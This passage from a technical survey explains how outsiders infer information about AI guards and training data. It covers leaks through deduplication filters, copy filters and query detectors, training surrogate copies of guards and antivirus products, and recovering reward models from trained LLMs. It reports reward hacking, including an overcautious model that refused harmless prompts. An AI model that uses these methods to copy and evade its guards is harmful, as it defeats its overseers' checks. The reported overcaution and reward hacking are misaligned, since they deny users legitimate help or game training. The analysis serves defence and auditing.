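Keeping one exact copy weakens the leak because the filter may keep the outsider's copy and delete the original. This protection largely disappears when the filter also removes near copies. An outsider can then contribute several records that each resemble the target but don't resemble each other enough to count as duplicates. The filter removes nearly all of these records if the target is present and keeps them if it is absent. Randomly changing the similarity threshold would not help much, because most of the records still behaved as intended when the observer's estimate of the threshold was off by 2%.

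This dependence can also break a formal privacy guarantee. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one record can change the probability of any training result only slightly. For a training method M, any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ, here 0.00001, is a small allowance for exceptions. Developers often limit each record's effect during training and add random noise to hide what remains.

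Differential privacy's guarantee covers the data that enters training, not the data people originally contributed. Debenedetti and colleagues added 256 near copies of one image to a dataset, removed duplicates, and then trained with differential privacy. Removing the original image before deduplication changed 256 records in the training data, but the noise was only enough to hide a change in one. The researchers estimated the true ε from how well they could tell whether the original image had been included.

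| Stated ε | Factor e^ε | Estimated ε, at least | Factor e^ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.5 | About 1,800 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 17 | About 24 million |
| 3 | 20 | 22 | About 3.6 billion |

The largest estimates deserve some caution because the researchers trained 128 models, far too few to observe a ratio of millions directly. These values must therefore depend on the statistical method that turned error rates into an ε. The guarantee fails regardless of the exact values, because one contributed record can change many of the records used in training.

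Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend removing duplicates. Without that step, models would leak more through ordinary memorisation, and differential privacy protects a record much less when it appears many times. But a correct privacy guarantee would have to account for the duplicate removal, and how to do this for complicated filters is still an open problem. If a company removes duplicates from its customers' messages before training a mail guard on them, the ε of the training step doesn't describe the customers' privacy.

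### What a filter against copying reveals

Some language models have an output filter that blocks passages copied from their training data. This protects authors and private data, but it also lets people infer what the data contained from the filter's behaviour. If the system fails to produce a passage that the main model would almost certainly have written, the passage was probably in the training data. Any passage the system does produce was not in the data, assuming the filter works perfectly.

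Debenedetti and colleagues used this to estimate when GitHub had last collected training data for its coding assistant, Copilot. They sampled changes that programmers had made to a popular open-source project over several years. With the filter on, Copilot could produce all the sampled code from after October 2021, but not most of the older code. This suggested a cutoff of October 2021, the same as for other OpenAI models from the time. The filter also appeared to block near matches, so a single blocked passage was weaker evidence than the change across the whole sample.

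The leak can be much more serious if the data contains secrets. In a simulation with GPT-Neo, a family of open language models, the researchers put 1,000 private encryption keys in the filter's list of forbidden text. They recovered about 90% of the keys, using an average of roughly 340,000 queries per key. The model had never been trained on these keys, so the leak came entirely from the filter. Differential privacy in training would not have prevented this, because it limits what the model learns, while the filter checks the original data directly.

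At one query per second, 340,000 queries take about four days, so rate limits would slow such an observer considerably. A better precaution is to remove secrets before building the training set or the filter's list. The filter then protects less material, but an observer can also learn less from it.

A tokenizer, which cuts text into units before a model reads it, can also leak information about its training data. It tends to store frequent strings as single units, so GPT-2's vocabulary includes the usernames of several prolific Reddit users. Debenedetti and colleagues recovered the complete vocabulary with about 820 million queries by exploiting the limit on how much text the model could read at once. They needed only about 30,000 queries per megabyte to learn how the tokenizer divided a given text. Such leaks are harmless if the tokenizer was built from public text, but one adapted to medical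 records or private mail could reveal unusual names.

### Detectors that remember everyone's queries

Many attacks on a classifier require a long series of similar queries. A detector can recognise such a series by storing a fingerprint of each query, a short code that stays similar when the query changes slightly. Some detectors compare fingerprints across all accounts, so a rejection can reveal another user's query.

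Debenedetti and colleagues tested a detector of this kind, which rejects a query if it closely resembles any earlier one. They submitted 1,000 images as if from ordinary users, then submitted the same images again along with 1,000 new ones. The detector rejected all the repeated images and none of the new ones, so an observer could use its rejections to tell which images other people had sent.

The perfect score is unsurprising, because the detector worked as designed and the test gave the observer the right images to try. In practice, an observer can only confirm a guess, and guessing a stranger's private photo or a long message is nearly impossible. The risk is greater when the observer already has the material, such as a leaked document or a known picture, and wants to find out whether somebody has submitted it.

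It is hard to keep users' queries private from each other and also catch an attacker who uses many accounts. Separate records for each account miss the attacker, while a shared record catches the attacker only because one user's reply depends on other users' queries. Detectors that look for attempts to copy a model would face the same choice. None that the researchers reviewed pooled queries across users, so all were vulnerable to such an attacker. A service that recognises AI-written text by comparing it with a store of earlier outputs has a similar problem, since anyone can check whether the model gave a particular answer to another user.

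Debenedetti and colleagues suggest a compromise but didn't test it. The detector could start rejecting queries when the number of similar earlier queries reaches a random threshold T, rather than at the first similar query. Suppose T is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to m, and the detector draws it once for each group of similar queries. An observer who keeps sending the same query will see the first rejection at query T if one stranger has already sent it, and at query T + 1 otherwise. The distributions of the first rejection in these two cases overlap except at their ends, so the total variation distance between them is 1/m. With m = 20, an observer who starts with even odds can guess correctly at most 52.5% of the time.

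This detector would react more slowly, allowing an attacker an average of 10.5 similar queries, whereas a detector that rejects the first repeat allows one. The delay matters little for attacks that need thousands of queries. The calculation also assumes that the observer gets only one threshold for each stranger's query. The experiment with near copies suggests how that assumption could fail. An observer might find several inputs that resemble the stranger's query but belong to different groups, and use them to measure the same thing several times.

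An operator can also pool queries across accounts without letting the result affect the next reply. The detector would record a suspicious series, and staff could review it later and close the accounts involved. A single probe would then reveal nothing immediately. However, an attacker could continue until the review, and the operator would still have to protect a shared record of everyone's queries.

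## Training a copy of the guard from the system's decisions

An outsider who can send messages and see what happens to them can save the results and use them to train a surrogate of the guard. Each saved message becomes a labelled example (x, b), where x is the message and b is 1 if the guard blocked it and 0 if it let it pass. Training adjusts the surrogate s until s(x) equals b on as many examples as possible. The usual measure of success is agreement, the share of m new messages on which the surrogate and the guard decide alike:

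agreement = (1/m) Σ 1[s(x_i) = b_i]

The term in the sum is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

The copy runs on the outsider's computer, so the outsider can study it for months without sending the real system another message. It gives a score for any input, even if the real guard only revealed verdicts. *Model Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2021) points out that an attacker with a faithful copy can work on it instead of sending the target queries that its owner might detect. The defender's logs therefore cover only the period when the outsider was collecting examples.

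The same study distinguishes theft, where the attacker wants a model that does the job as well as the original but may make different mistakes, from reconnaissance, where the attacker wants a model that makes the same decisions, including the mistakes. The aim determines what to do with examples that the guard got wrong. Ali and Eshete (2020), in *Best-Effort Adversarial Approximation of Black-Box Malware Classifiers*, considered dropping such examples, correcting their labels or keeping them unchanged. They kept them unchanged because training on corrected labels would make the surrogate imitate a more accurate classifier than the deployed one.

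The copy needn't resemble the guard internally. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) trains a small neural network on the decisions of a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of 200 decision trees. Ali and Eshete turned program files into images and retrained the last layer of a public image classifier on them, although the models they were copying had learned from the files' bytes and other properties.

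An outsider gets worse training examples from an isolated guard than from these classifiers. If an output filter blocks a draft answer, the outsider knows the prompt but never sees the draft. A surrogate trained on such data learns which prompts tend to lead to a block, and that depends on what the main model writes as well as on the filter. Some apparent blocks may also be refusals by the main model.

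### Exposed scores and bare decisions

A score makes copying much easier than a verdict does. Suppose a guard measures d features of a message, multiplies each by a weight and adds a constant:

score(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + β

The guard has d weights and one constant, so an outsider who knows the features has d + 1 unknowns. Each exposed score gives one equation. Once the outsider has d + 1 independent equations (none follows from the others), they can solve for the exact weights.

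For example, suppose a filter counts only links and exclamation marks. A message with neither scores 1, a message with one link scores 3, and a message with one exclamation mark scores 1.5. The constant is therefore 1, each link adds 2, and each exclamation mark adds 0.5. These three scores are enough to reconstruct the filter, so anyone who has them can calculate that a message with two links and four exclamation marks would score 7.

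Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, applied this to logistic regression, which turns the sum into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Computing ln(p/(1 − p)) recovers the sum. They trained two models in their own accounts at Amazon's machine learning service and then copied them from outside. The copies needed 650 and 1,485 queries, took less than three minutes each, and matched the originals on every input tested.

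Hiding the scores makes copying slower. With class labels alone, Tramèr and colleagues still built copies that matched their targets on more than 99% of inputs, but some needed up to 100 times as many queries. The extra expense was still modest. Google then let model owners charge as little as $0.50 per 1,000 queries, so 1,485 queries could cost 74 cents, and 100 times as many about $74.

They also distinguished direct queries, in which the outsider sets the features, from indirect ones, in which the outsider submits raw material such as an email and the service extracts the features by a method that may be secret. Queries to an isolated guard are always indirect. The d + 1 calculation is therefore a best case for the outsider, who may first have to work out which features the guard uses.

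### How many decisions are enough

For bare decisions, learning theory gives a standard estimate of the number of examples n that are enough:

n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε

H is the set of policies the guard might have, |H| is their number, and ln is the natural logarithm. The error ε is the largest share of messages on which the outsider will let the copy differ from the guard's decision. The risk δ is the accepted chance that misleading examples will produce a copy with an error above ε.

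A policy that differs from the guard on more than a share ε of messages agrees with it on n random messages with a probability below (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). With |H| candidate policies, the probability that any such policy agrees with the guard on all n messages is at most |H|e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives the formula.

For example, 20 rules that can each be on or off give 2²⁰ candidate policies, or about a million. With δ = 0.05, the number of examples depends on ε as follows.

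| Accepted error ε | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 338 |
| 0.01 | 1,686 |
| 0.001 | 16,859 |
| 0.0001 | 168,587 |

Adding another rule doubles the number of candidates but requires only about 14 more examples at ε = 0.05. Making the copy 500 times more precise requires 500 times as many examples, about 169,000. Even a complicated policy can therefore be copied coarsely from relatively few examples, but matching it on rare cases takes many more.

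A copy trained on 338 examples can be nearly useless when the cases that matter are rare. If a guard blocks one message in a thousand, a copy that never blocks anything agrees with it 99.9% of the time, so a later comparison has to correct agreement for chance. An error ε of 0.05 is far too high for such a guard. At ε = 0.0001, the copy makes at most one wrong decision for every ten messages the guard blocks. If one of the guard's rules concerns a topic found in one message in 10,000, the chance that 338 ordinary messages include that topic is about 3%.

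The bound depends on several assumptions:

- The guard's true policy is one of the candidates in H.
- The guard always gives the same decision on the same message, and the outsider records it correctly.
- The examples are independent random draws from the same kind of messages on which the copy will later be judged.
- The outsider can find a candidate that fits every example.

All four conditions are harder to meet when the guard is isolated. The second fails if the outsider records a main model's refusal as a block, or if the guard is updated halfway through the collection. If no candidate matches the guard exactly, the outsider has to estimate each candidate's error rate. The usual worst-case formula then has ε² in the denominator, so estimating every error rate to within 0.05 takes 3,511 examples instead of 338.

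An outsider who chooses the messages may need far fewer examples than the bound suggests. Each verdict carries at most one bit, so no method can always identify one of 2²⁰ policies with fewer than 20 verdicts, but a method that came close to this minimum would need far fewer than 338. The messages would have to lie near the guard's borderline, so they would look less like ordinary traffic. Query limits matter most against an outsider who needs the rare cases, since almost any limit would allow a few hundred messages.

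### The Proofpoint case

Exposed scores can be enough to copy a classifier, as happened with Proofpoint Email Protection, a mail gateway that included its scores in email headers. Will Pearce and Nick Landers collected the scores and trained the copy. They presented the work on 7 September 2019 at DerbyCon, a security conference. DerbyCon's *42* (2019) describes their talk as a survey of uses of machine learning for the attackers' side of security exercises. Pearce and Landers published their code and the scored datasets in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (2019).

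The header was meant for Proofpoint's customers, but outsiders could receive it too. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains that the gateway could pass a message for a nonexistent address on to the customer's own mail server, which then returned a bounce message that could include the header. Outsiders could therefore collect labelled examples from these bounce messages.

On 30 March 2020, the case entered the CVE catalogue of publicly known security flaws as CVE-2019-20634. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, the official record, rates it 3.7 out of 10, or "Low", on version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. The score reflects an attack that is difficult but works over the network without an account or any action by a user, and that causes a small loss of confidentiality and no direct loss of integrity or availability. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the entry at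 Spain's national cybersecurity institute, also gives a score of 4.3, or "Medium", on the older version 2.0 of the system.

The low score is reasonable for the leak alone. It barely accounts for what somebody could do with the copy later, because a phishing message that gets through causes damage in the recipient's mailbox, not in the filter. The catalogue's categories also fit the case badly. NIST files it under "Incorrect Comparison", a type of programming error, although the filter calculated and compared its scores as its designers intended.

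Proofpoint didn't deny that its scores could train a copy, and its own version of the rating lists the report as confirmed and the published code as functional. But it disputed how useful the copy was. It said the researchers had modelled an interim score from a spam engine called MLX, which the product didn't use directly for blocking. Most customers also ran a newer engine that updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient, so a batch of old scores could not reproduce it. Proofpoint also said that it updated its spam rules every five minutes and that MLX did not detect viruses or malware.

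AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, gives a less reassuring account, in which the researchers used what they learned from the copy to get past the live system. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict. An interim score can help predict a final decision without determining it, and a customer who relied mainly on MLX had less protection than one with the newer engine. Neither account measures how often what the researchers learned from the copy worked against a typical customer's settings, which would settle the matter.

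Proofpoint recommended that customers turn on a feature that checks whether a recipient exists before the gateway passes a message on, which stops the bounces described above. Removing the header was optional. Proofpoint stated that removing it did not affect the filter's core functionality, though customers' other systems could no longer read the scores. Removing the header addresses more of the leak than the recipient check does, because the check leaves the scores in mail that reaches a real mailbox.

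### Copies of antivirus products

Antivirus programs usually give only a verdict, so they are a better test of what an outsider can learn without scores. In *Stealing and Evading Malware Classifiers and Antivirus at Low False Positive Conditions*, Rigaki and Garcia (2022) copied three public malware classifiers and four of the ten leading antivirus products for home users. For the public classifiers, the best type of copy reached 97.8% to 99% agreement using less than 4% as much data as the originals were trained on. For the commercial products, the best method reached at least 97% agreement with no more than 4,000 queries each. The researchers compared the copies at false positive rates of 1% or lower because an antivirus program that deletes harmless system files is unusable.

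Four thousand examples is far fewer than the learning bound would suggest for a neural network. If a network has a million weights of 16 bits each, |H| is 2 to the power of 16 million, and the bound is about 222 million examples at ε = 0.05. That number is enough even in the worst case. Rigaki and Garcia began with a network that had already learned from other malware data, and they used the copy's uncertainty to choose which files to scan next. Much of the information an antivirus program uses is common knowledge about malware, so the copy only had to learn where one product differed.

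The test was still easier than copying an isolated guard. An antivirus program runs on the user's own computer, and the user can scan any file and get a verdict on exactly that file. There is no main model in between whose refusals an attacker could mistake for blocks. Rigaki and Garcia also note that heavy use of a product becomes easy to detect once the product is connected to the internet. Their results show how little data a copy can need under conditions that favor the attacker.

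Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Black Box*, repeated the exercise with eleven products, ten of them commercial, and with no limit on queries. Copies of the kind Rigaki and Garcia designed reached average agreements of 94.7% and 94.5%, and the team's own copies reached 97.4%. The researchers argued that such figures do not show that the copy has learned what the product looks for.

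Many antivirus decisions depend on a few particular bytes, because the program compares files with stored patterns of known malware. For 93% of the malicious files in the study, fewer than 20 bytes determined the verdict. A copy trained only on verdicts has little chance of finding those bytes in a file of up to a million bytes. It instead learns general features of malicious files, which usually lead to the same verdict. But changing one decisive byte can reverse the product's verdict while the copy still flags the file, and a slight change to the file's general features can reverse the copy's verdict while the product still flags it.

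To test this, the researchers altered 2,000 malicious files in ways that kept them working. The older types of copy had correctly flagged the originals, but they flagged only 62.5% and 59.5% of the altered versions. The researchers' own copies, which had also learned from data about the decisive bytes, still flagged 89.9%. These percentages come only from the copies' output, so they show that the older copies were brittle but don't directly measure how often they disagreed with the products. A separate test, which used different alterations, suggests that the products were less brittle. They still caught on average between 79% and 91% of files altered by two general methods.

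The finer copies also required far more access. Collecting the data took an average of 66.5 queries per malicious file, or at least eight million queries for the 120,573 files. Rigaki and Garcia needed no more than 4,000 queries per product. This difference fits the learning bound, which implies that copying the fine boundary takes many more queries than copying the general policy. A chatbot operator who watches for unusual use would probably notice millions of queries from one customer.

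The copies lost accuracy slowly as the products were updated. Across seven of the products, average agreement with the copies fell from 97.5% to 96.4% after three months and 95.9% after seven. Yang, Wang and colleagues used the same files each time, so the figures show how little the products' verdicts on old malware changed. A copy would probably do worse on malware that appeared after its training. Even so, the result weakens the general argument that frequent updates make a copy useless, which was part of Proofpoint's defence. It doesn't affect Proofpoint's stronger point about an engine that scores each recipient's mail differently.

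### Copies that agree with the guard but not with each other

Many different copies can also agree closely with the same original. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) copied classifiers that predicted income, employment and house moves from US census data. They made thousands of variants of each copy by randomly switching off between 1% and 10% of its units. With one of their two copying methods, agreement with the original stayed above 91% on all three tasks.

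Two measures describe the conflict between models. Discrepancy is the largest share of people on whom any single variant disagrees with a reference model. For the income task, it was between 8% and 10% even when few units were off. Ambiguity is the share of people on whom at least one variant disagrees with the reference model, and it ranged from 20% to 100%.

The ambiguity figures sound worse than they are because each set contained 5,000 variants. If each variant differed from the reference on a random 0.1% of people, 99.3% of people would still get a conflicting prediction from at least one. On the house-moves task, ambiguity reached 100% although discrepancy stayed close to zero. Discrepancy is the more useful measure here because an outsider usually has only one copy. The discrepancy figures suggest that two equally good copies could disagree on one case in ten, and the outsider could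 not tell which was right without querying the real system.

Baltz and colleagues found that the variants also differed in how they treated racial groups. An auditor who copies a hidden filter to check whether it wrongly blocks one group more than another could get an answer that depends on which copy training produced. However, the variants were random alterations of one copy rather than separately trained copies, and none of the originals was a guard, so the size of the problem for filters is unknown.

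Results from different copying studies are also hard to compare, because researchers design and evaluate the attacks in different ways, as Mayer (2025) found in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*. Results also depend heavily on the test inputs, since a copy can match its target on ordinary inputs but fail on unusual ones, which matter most for a guard. To catch such failures, Tramèr and colleagues measured error both on data like the original training data and on points spread evenly over all possible inputs.

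### When a copy and a guard make the same mistakes

Two models trained on similar data tend to make the same errors, which is called transfer. For example, some guards trained on the same public dataset learned the same shortcut of treating refusal wording as a sign of safety. A surrogate also tends to share the guard's errors because its training labels are the guard's verdicts. Transfer makes a copy useful to an attacker, who can search privately for inputs that the copy misclassifies and expect the real guard to misclassify some of them too.

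Published figures for accuracy and agreement are enough to calculate how far errors transfer on ordinary inputs. When there are only two verdicts, the guard and the copy disagree exactly when one of them is wrong and the other right. If the guard is wrong on a share e_g of inputs, the copy is wrong on a share e_s, and they disagree on a share D, then

both wrong = (e_g + e_s − D)/2

The next table applies this to the more accurate of the two older types of copy that Yang, Wang and colleagues trained. All figures are percentages, and the last column gives the share of the copy's errors that the product also makes.

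| Product | Product wrong | Copy wrong | Disagree | Both wrong | Copy's errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FProtect | 33.8 | 38.2 | 5.2 | 33.4 | 87 |
| Vba32 | 16.0 | 19.6 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 74 |
| ClamAV | 6.1 | 10.3 | 7.1 | 4.7 | 45 |
| Windows Defender | 3.3 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 2.1 | 38 |
| Average of all eleven | 8.5 | 11.7 | 5.3 | 7.4 | 64 |

The copy of Windows Defender learned some of the product's own mistakes. The share of files that both got wrong was more than ten times the roughly 0.2% expected if their errors were unrelated. Transfer was strongest for FProtect, the least accurate product, which was wrong about a third of the files. Its copy reproduced almost all of those errors. A copy of an accurate guard has fewer mistakes to learn from, and more of its errors are its own.

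The same calculation gives a much weaker result for Ali and Eshete's copy. Their target was 97.8% accurate, the copy was 91% accurate, and the two agreed on 90% of files. If all three figures apply to similar files, both were wrong on only about 0.6% of them, so the target misclassified roughly one in 15 of the files that the copy got wrong. These estimates are rough because the figures are rounded, but 90% agreement is barely more than the 89% that two unrelated classifiers with those accuracies would reach because both are usually right. The copy was a fairly good malware detector, but there is little evidence that it had learned this target's decisions.

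Transfer can also fail on deliberately altered inputs. When Rigaki and Garcia tested altered files that evaded their copies of the four antivirus products, the files often evaded two of the products but seldom the other two, even though all four copies had high agreement with the originals. Agreement is measured on ordinary files, and an altered file can be unlike any example the copy was trained on. *MAB-Malware* (2020) found that errors transferred more between two commercial products that both gave weight to the same feature of a file.

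A defender can use these differences by building a guard that combines several kinds of evidence, such as stored patterns, a learned classifier and the behaviour of a program. Such a guard is harder to imitate with one model trained on one kind of data. It also costs more to run and maintain, and each component adds false positives unless the operator raises the thresholds. Private training data may also reduce the transfer that comes from shared data, but not the transfer that comes from training a copy on the guard's verdicts.

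### The 2025 study of chatbot guardrails

Much of the concern about copying chatbot guards comes from *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*. It reported a rule matching rate above 0.92 on ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 for less than $85 in fees, though this claim is narrower than it sounds.

All three targets were complete commercial systems. The study used only their final replies, which didn't show whether a guard had blocked a request or the main model had declined it. This combined behaviour fits the study's broad definition of a guardrail, but a copy of it isn't a copy of an isolated guard. If a system's main model refuses most harmful requests and its guard blocks none, as in the tests with requests in pictures, a surrogate trained on the replies could match the system well without learning anything about the guard.

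The rule matching rate doesn't measure blocking either. It comes from single-choice questions about values across nine philosophical and ethical dimensions. The surrogate was a version of Llama 3.1 that Meta had already trained to follow instructions, and two such models can share many common moral opinions even if neither copied the other. The rate would be more informative if compared with the same model's score before the copying began.

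The study also compares each system with its copy more directly, by scoring the toxicity of their replies. Lower scores mean safer replies. The table shows scores from two of the three judges, Llama Guard and GPT-4o.

| Test and system | Llama Guard, original | Llama Guard, copy | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, ChatGPT | 0.025 | 0.201 | 0.170 | 0.375 |
| Jailbreaks, DeepSeek | 0.114 | 0.277 | 0.450 | 0.480 |
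| Jailbreaks, Qwen3 | 0.054 | 0.294 | 0.390 | 0.520 |
| Prompt injection, ChatGPT | 0.164 | 0.219 | 0.528 | 0.470 |
| Prompt injection, DeepSeek | 0.151 | 0.239 | 0.490 | 0.473 |
| Prompt injection, Qwen3 | 0.213 | 0.253 | 0.570 | 0.560 |

On jailbreaks, the copy of ChatGPT was far more permissive than the original, with a Llama Guard score eight times as high. The results for prompt injection were closer, and GPT-4o judged the copies slightly safer than the originals. But similar averages don't prove that a copy and its original gave unsafe replies to the same prompts, which is what agreement is supposed to measure.

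The study also tested whether the copies could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. On the jailbreak set, the copy of ChatGPT recognised 85% of the harmful prompts, and its precision and accuracy imply a false positive rate of about 5%. These figures compare the copy's decisions with the dataset's labels, not with ChatGPT's decisions. As with Ali and Eshete's malware detector, they show that the copy was a reasonable classifier but not whether it had learned ChatGPT's policy.

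Nobody appears to have published an independent replication or detailed critique of the study by October 2026. The results support the conclusion that an outsider with a small budget can train a model to respond to harmful requests somewhat more like a commercial chatbot. They don't establish whether the same budget would be enough to train a useful copy of the filter behind the chatbot. A researcher could test this by placing a known guard in front of a known main model and training one surrogate with the guard on and another with it off. Comparing both surrogates with the guard's private log of blocks would show how much of the guard's policy, if any, the first surrogate had copied.

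## Recovering safety judgements that training has built into a model

A surrogate trained on a chatbot's replies may copy only the main model's refusals, but a defensive model, such as the reward model used in training, often helped shape those refusals. Outsiders can't query or time the reward model, because it no longer runs. However, training makes the main model more likely to give answers that the reward model scored highly, so anyone who can compare the main model before and after training can partly work out how the reward model scored answers.

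### The trace that a reward leaves

Developers usually don't let the main model chase reward without limit. They subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* methods rest on a known solution to this problem, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out. The best possible model under such a penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that depends exponentially on its reward. Solving for the reward gives

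reward(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + c(x)

- x is the prompt and y a complete answer to it.
- π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, and π(y|x) is the same probability after training.
- β is the strength of the penalty.
- c(x) is a number that depends on the prompt but is the same for every answer to it.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a refusal and a helpful reply. Each has a probability of 0.5 before training. After training, the refusal has a probability of 0.8 and the reply 0.2. With β = 0.1, the first term is 0.1 × ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.047 for the refusal and 0.1 × ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.092 for the reply. The reward model therefore scored the refusal 0.139 higher.

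The two rewards could have been 0.139 and 0, or 5.139 and 5. Both pairs lead to the same trained model, because the probabilities of all answers to a prompt must add up to 1, so adding the same amount to every answer's reward leaves them unchanged. The model's behaviour therefore contains no information about that amount, c(x). An outsider can learn that the reward model scored a refusal above a particular reply to the same prompt, but not whether it scored that refusal above an answer to a different prompt.

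The penalty strength, β, is usually secret as well. If β were 0.2, the same probabilities would imply a reward difference of 0.277, so an outsider who doesn't know β learns only the order of the answers and the relative size of the gaps. The formula also assumes that training reached the best possible model. If training stopped early, the formula gives a reward that would explain the model's behaviour but may differ from the one the developers used.

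*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses the relation in the opposite direction, training the main model directly on people's choices between answers, without a separate reward model. A developer who uses this method has no reward model to hide, and the preferences exist only in the main model.

### When answers are long

When only two answers are possible, an outsider could compare the models by counting how often each gives each answer. With a hundred answers from each model, the difference of 0.139 would have a standard error of about 0.03. Counting doesn't work for ordinary replies, which run to hundreds of tokens and almost never repeat word for word.

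Token probabilities solve this problem. A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and an answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Someone who can get these log-probabilities from both models can compute the reward difference between any two answers to a prompt. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) extracts a separate reward for each token from a model trained to imitate expert answers. Each token's log-probability equals its task reward plus a second term, and these second terms largely cancel over a whole answer.

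Without token probabilities, an outsider has to infer the reward from samples of text. This is a case of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal that would explain observed behaviour. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) review its uses in training language models in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*. Defenders are interested in it for auditing because a learned reward is hard to inspect, even for its owner (*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, 2025).

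### An early test on toxic language

*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on two small open Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The researchers trained both to write less toxic text, using a known reward model, and then tried to recover that reward. Their method pairs a toxic text from before training with a non-toxic one from after it and adjusts a scoring layer until the non-toxic text scores higher by a set margin. The layer takes the original model's internal activations as input, so the method needs that model's weights as well as outputs from before and after training.

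The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one. As with some of the copied malware classifiers, these figures measure agreement with the dataset's labels, not with the original reward model. The appendix gives a weaker result for the smaller model, whose recovered reward recognised 99.2% of the non-toxic test sentences but only 50% of the toxic ones, which is 74.6% accuracy on a balanced test set. The experiment also assumed that the earlier texts were toxic and the later ones were not, whereas real outputs are more mixed.

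Joselowitz and colleagues then used the recovered rewards to train the starting models again. The table shows the estimated probability of toxic output on a public set of prompts.

| Model | Before training | Trained with the original reward | Trained with the recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 12.38% | 6.71% | 6.15% |
| Pythia 410M | 23.65% | 22.16% | 22.29% |

The first row is the better evidence because the original training nearly halved toxicity, and training with the recovered reward did too. The original training had so little effect on the larger model that a matching result is weak evidence.

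In a further test, the original training had barely changed the models. The reward recovered from the smaller one was then right 50% of the time, no better than chance. The relation predicts this result, because if the two models are identical, the logarithm is zero for every answer and carries no information about the reward model.

The experiment also shows that several rewards can fit one model, because the method only requires one kind of text to score above the other. The recovery ran for 60 rounds and produced a slightly different reward after each. Eight of the rewards for the smaller model had an F1 above 0.80, but some of these gave toxic text strongly negative scores while others mainly gave harmless text high ones. Joselowitz and colleagues see this as an advantage, since a developer can choose the version that suits the task, but it is a serious limit for someone who wants to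 know what the original reward model computed. When Joselowitz and colleagues reworded a harmless paragraph, the original model's score only rose from 5.21 to 5.28, but the score recovered from the smaller model fell from 14.29 to 6.62.

### Recovering a reward from outputs alone

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) recovered rewards from a much larger model using only sampled answers. For each prompt, they collected one answer from the trained model and four from the starting model. They then trained a scoring network to pick out the trained model's answer.

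The earlier example shows why this works. Suppose each model gives one answer, and one answer is the refusal and the other is the helpful reply. The chance that the trained model gave the refusal is proportional to 0.8 × 0.5, and the chance that it gave the reply is proportional to 0.2 × 0.5, so the odds are four to one that it gave the refusal. A network that has learned these odds scores the refusal ln 4 = 1.386 higher than the reply, and multiplying by β = 0.1 gives the reward difference of 0.139 again. The network does not need the probability of any text, and c(x) cancels because all the candidates answer the same prompt.

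Beigi and colleagues tested the method on five known reward models, with Llama-2-7B as the starting model. The rank correlation between the recovered and original rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, with an average of 0.865. According to the paper's introduction, the correlation was at least 0.89 in every configuration, but only one reached that figure in the detailed results. The recovered and original rewards favoured the same answer of a pair in 83.8% to 87.8% of cases. These figures would be more informative alongside the agreement between two of the original reward models, because all five are meant to reflect human preferences and may rank many answers alike without any copying.

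Accuracy depended on how much text the researchers collected.

| Contrasting pairs | Rank correlation | Preferences that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.79 | 80.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.84 | 84.1% |
| 25,000 | 0.87 | 86.5% |
| 50,000 | 0.89 | 87.8% |
| 100,000 | 0.89 | 88.1% |

Five thousand requests is a small number for a busy chatbot, and the requests can be ordinary, so an operator who watches for unusual content would have little reason to notice them.

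The researchers also trained new models with the recovered rewards. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the new models' answers to the originals' in 45.8% to 49.2% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference. Direct preference optimization, with the trained model's answers as the preferred ones, did slightly better at 49.6%. Someone who only wants to reproduce the behaviour therefore doesn't need the recovered reward, which is useful for understanding the training.

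### Finding and repairing reward hacking

*IR³* is mainly a defensive method for finding reward hacking, which happens when a model earns high scores by exploiting a flaw in the reward model instead of giving better answers. For example, if the reward model favours long answers, the main model learns to pad its answers.

Beigi and colleagues split the recovered score into a sum of many small contributions, each from a feature of the text that people can inspect. They then flagged every feature that contributed unusually much to the scores of known hacked answers compared with ordinary ones. In a model that had become too cautious, the 19 flagged features fell into three groups: refusal templates, hedging and safety phrases. This resembles the flaw in guards that treat refusal wording as a sign of safety. The combined score of the flagged features separated hacked answers from others with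 an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91 across three kinds of hacking.

The owner can then retrain the model with the flagged features removed from the reward or penalised. In the overcautious model, penalising these features cut refusals of harmless prompts from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful prompts rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. This is an unusually good result, since loosening a safeguard normally lets more harm through. A lighter version, which trains the model on the best of its own answers, cut refusals of harmless prompts to 11.5% and took 5 to 10 hours of graphics processor time instead of 20 to 50.

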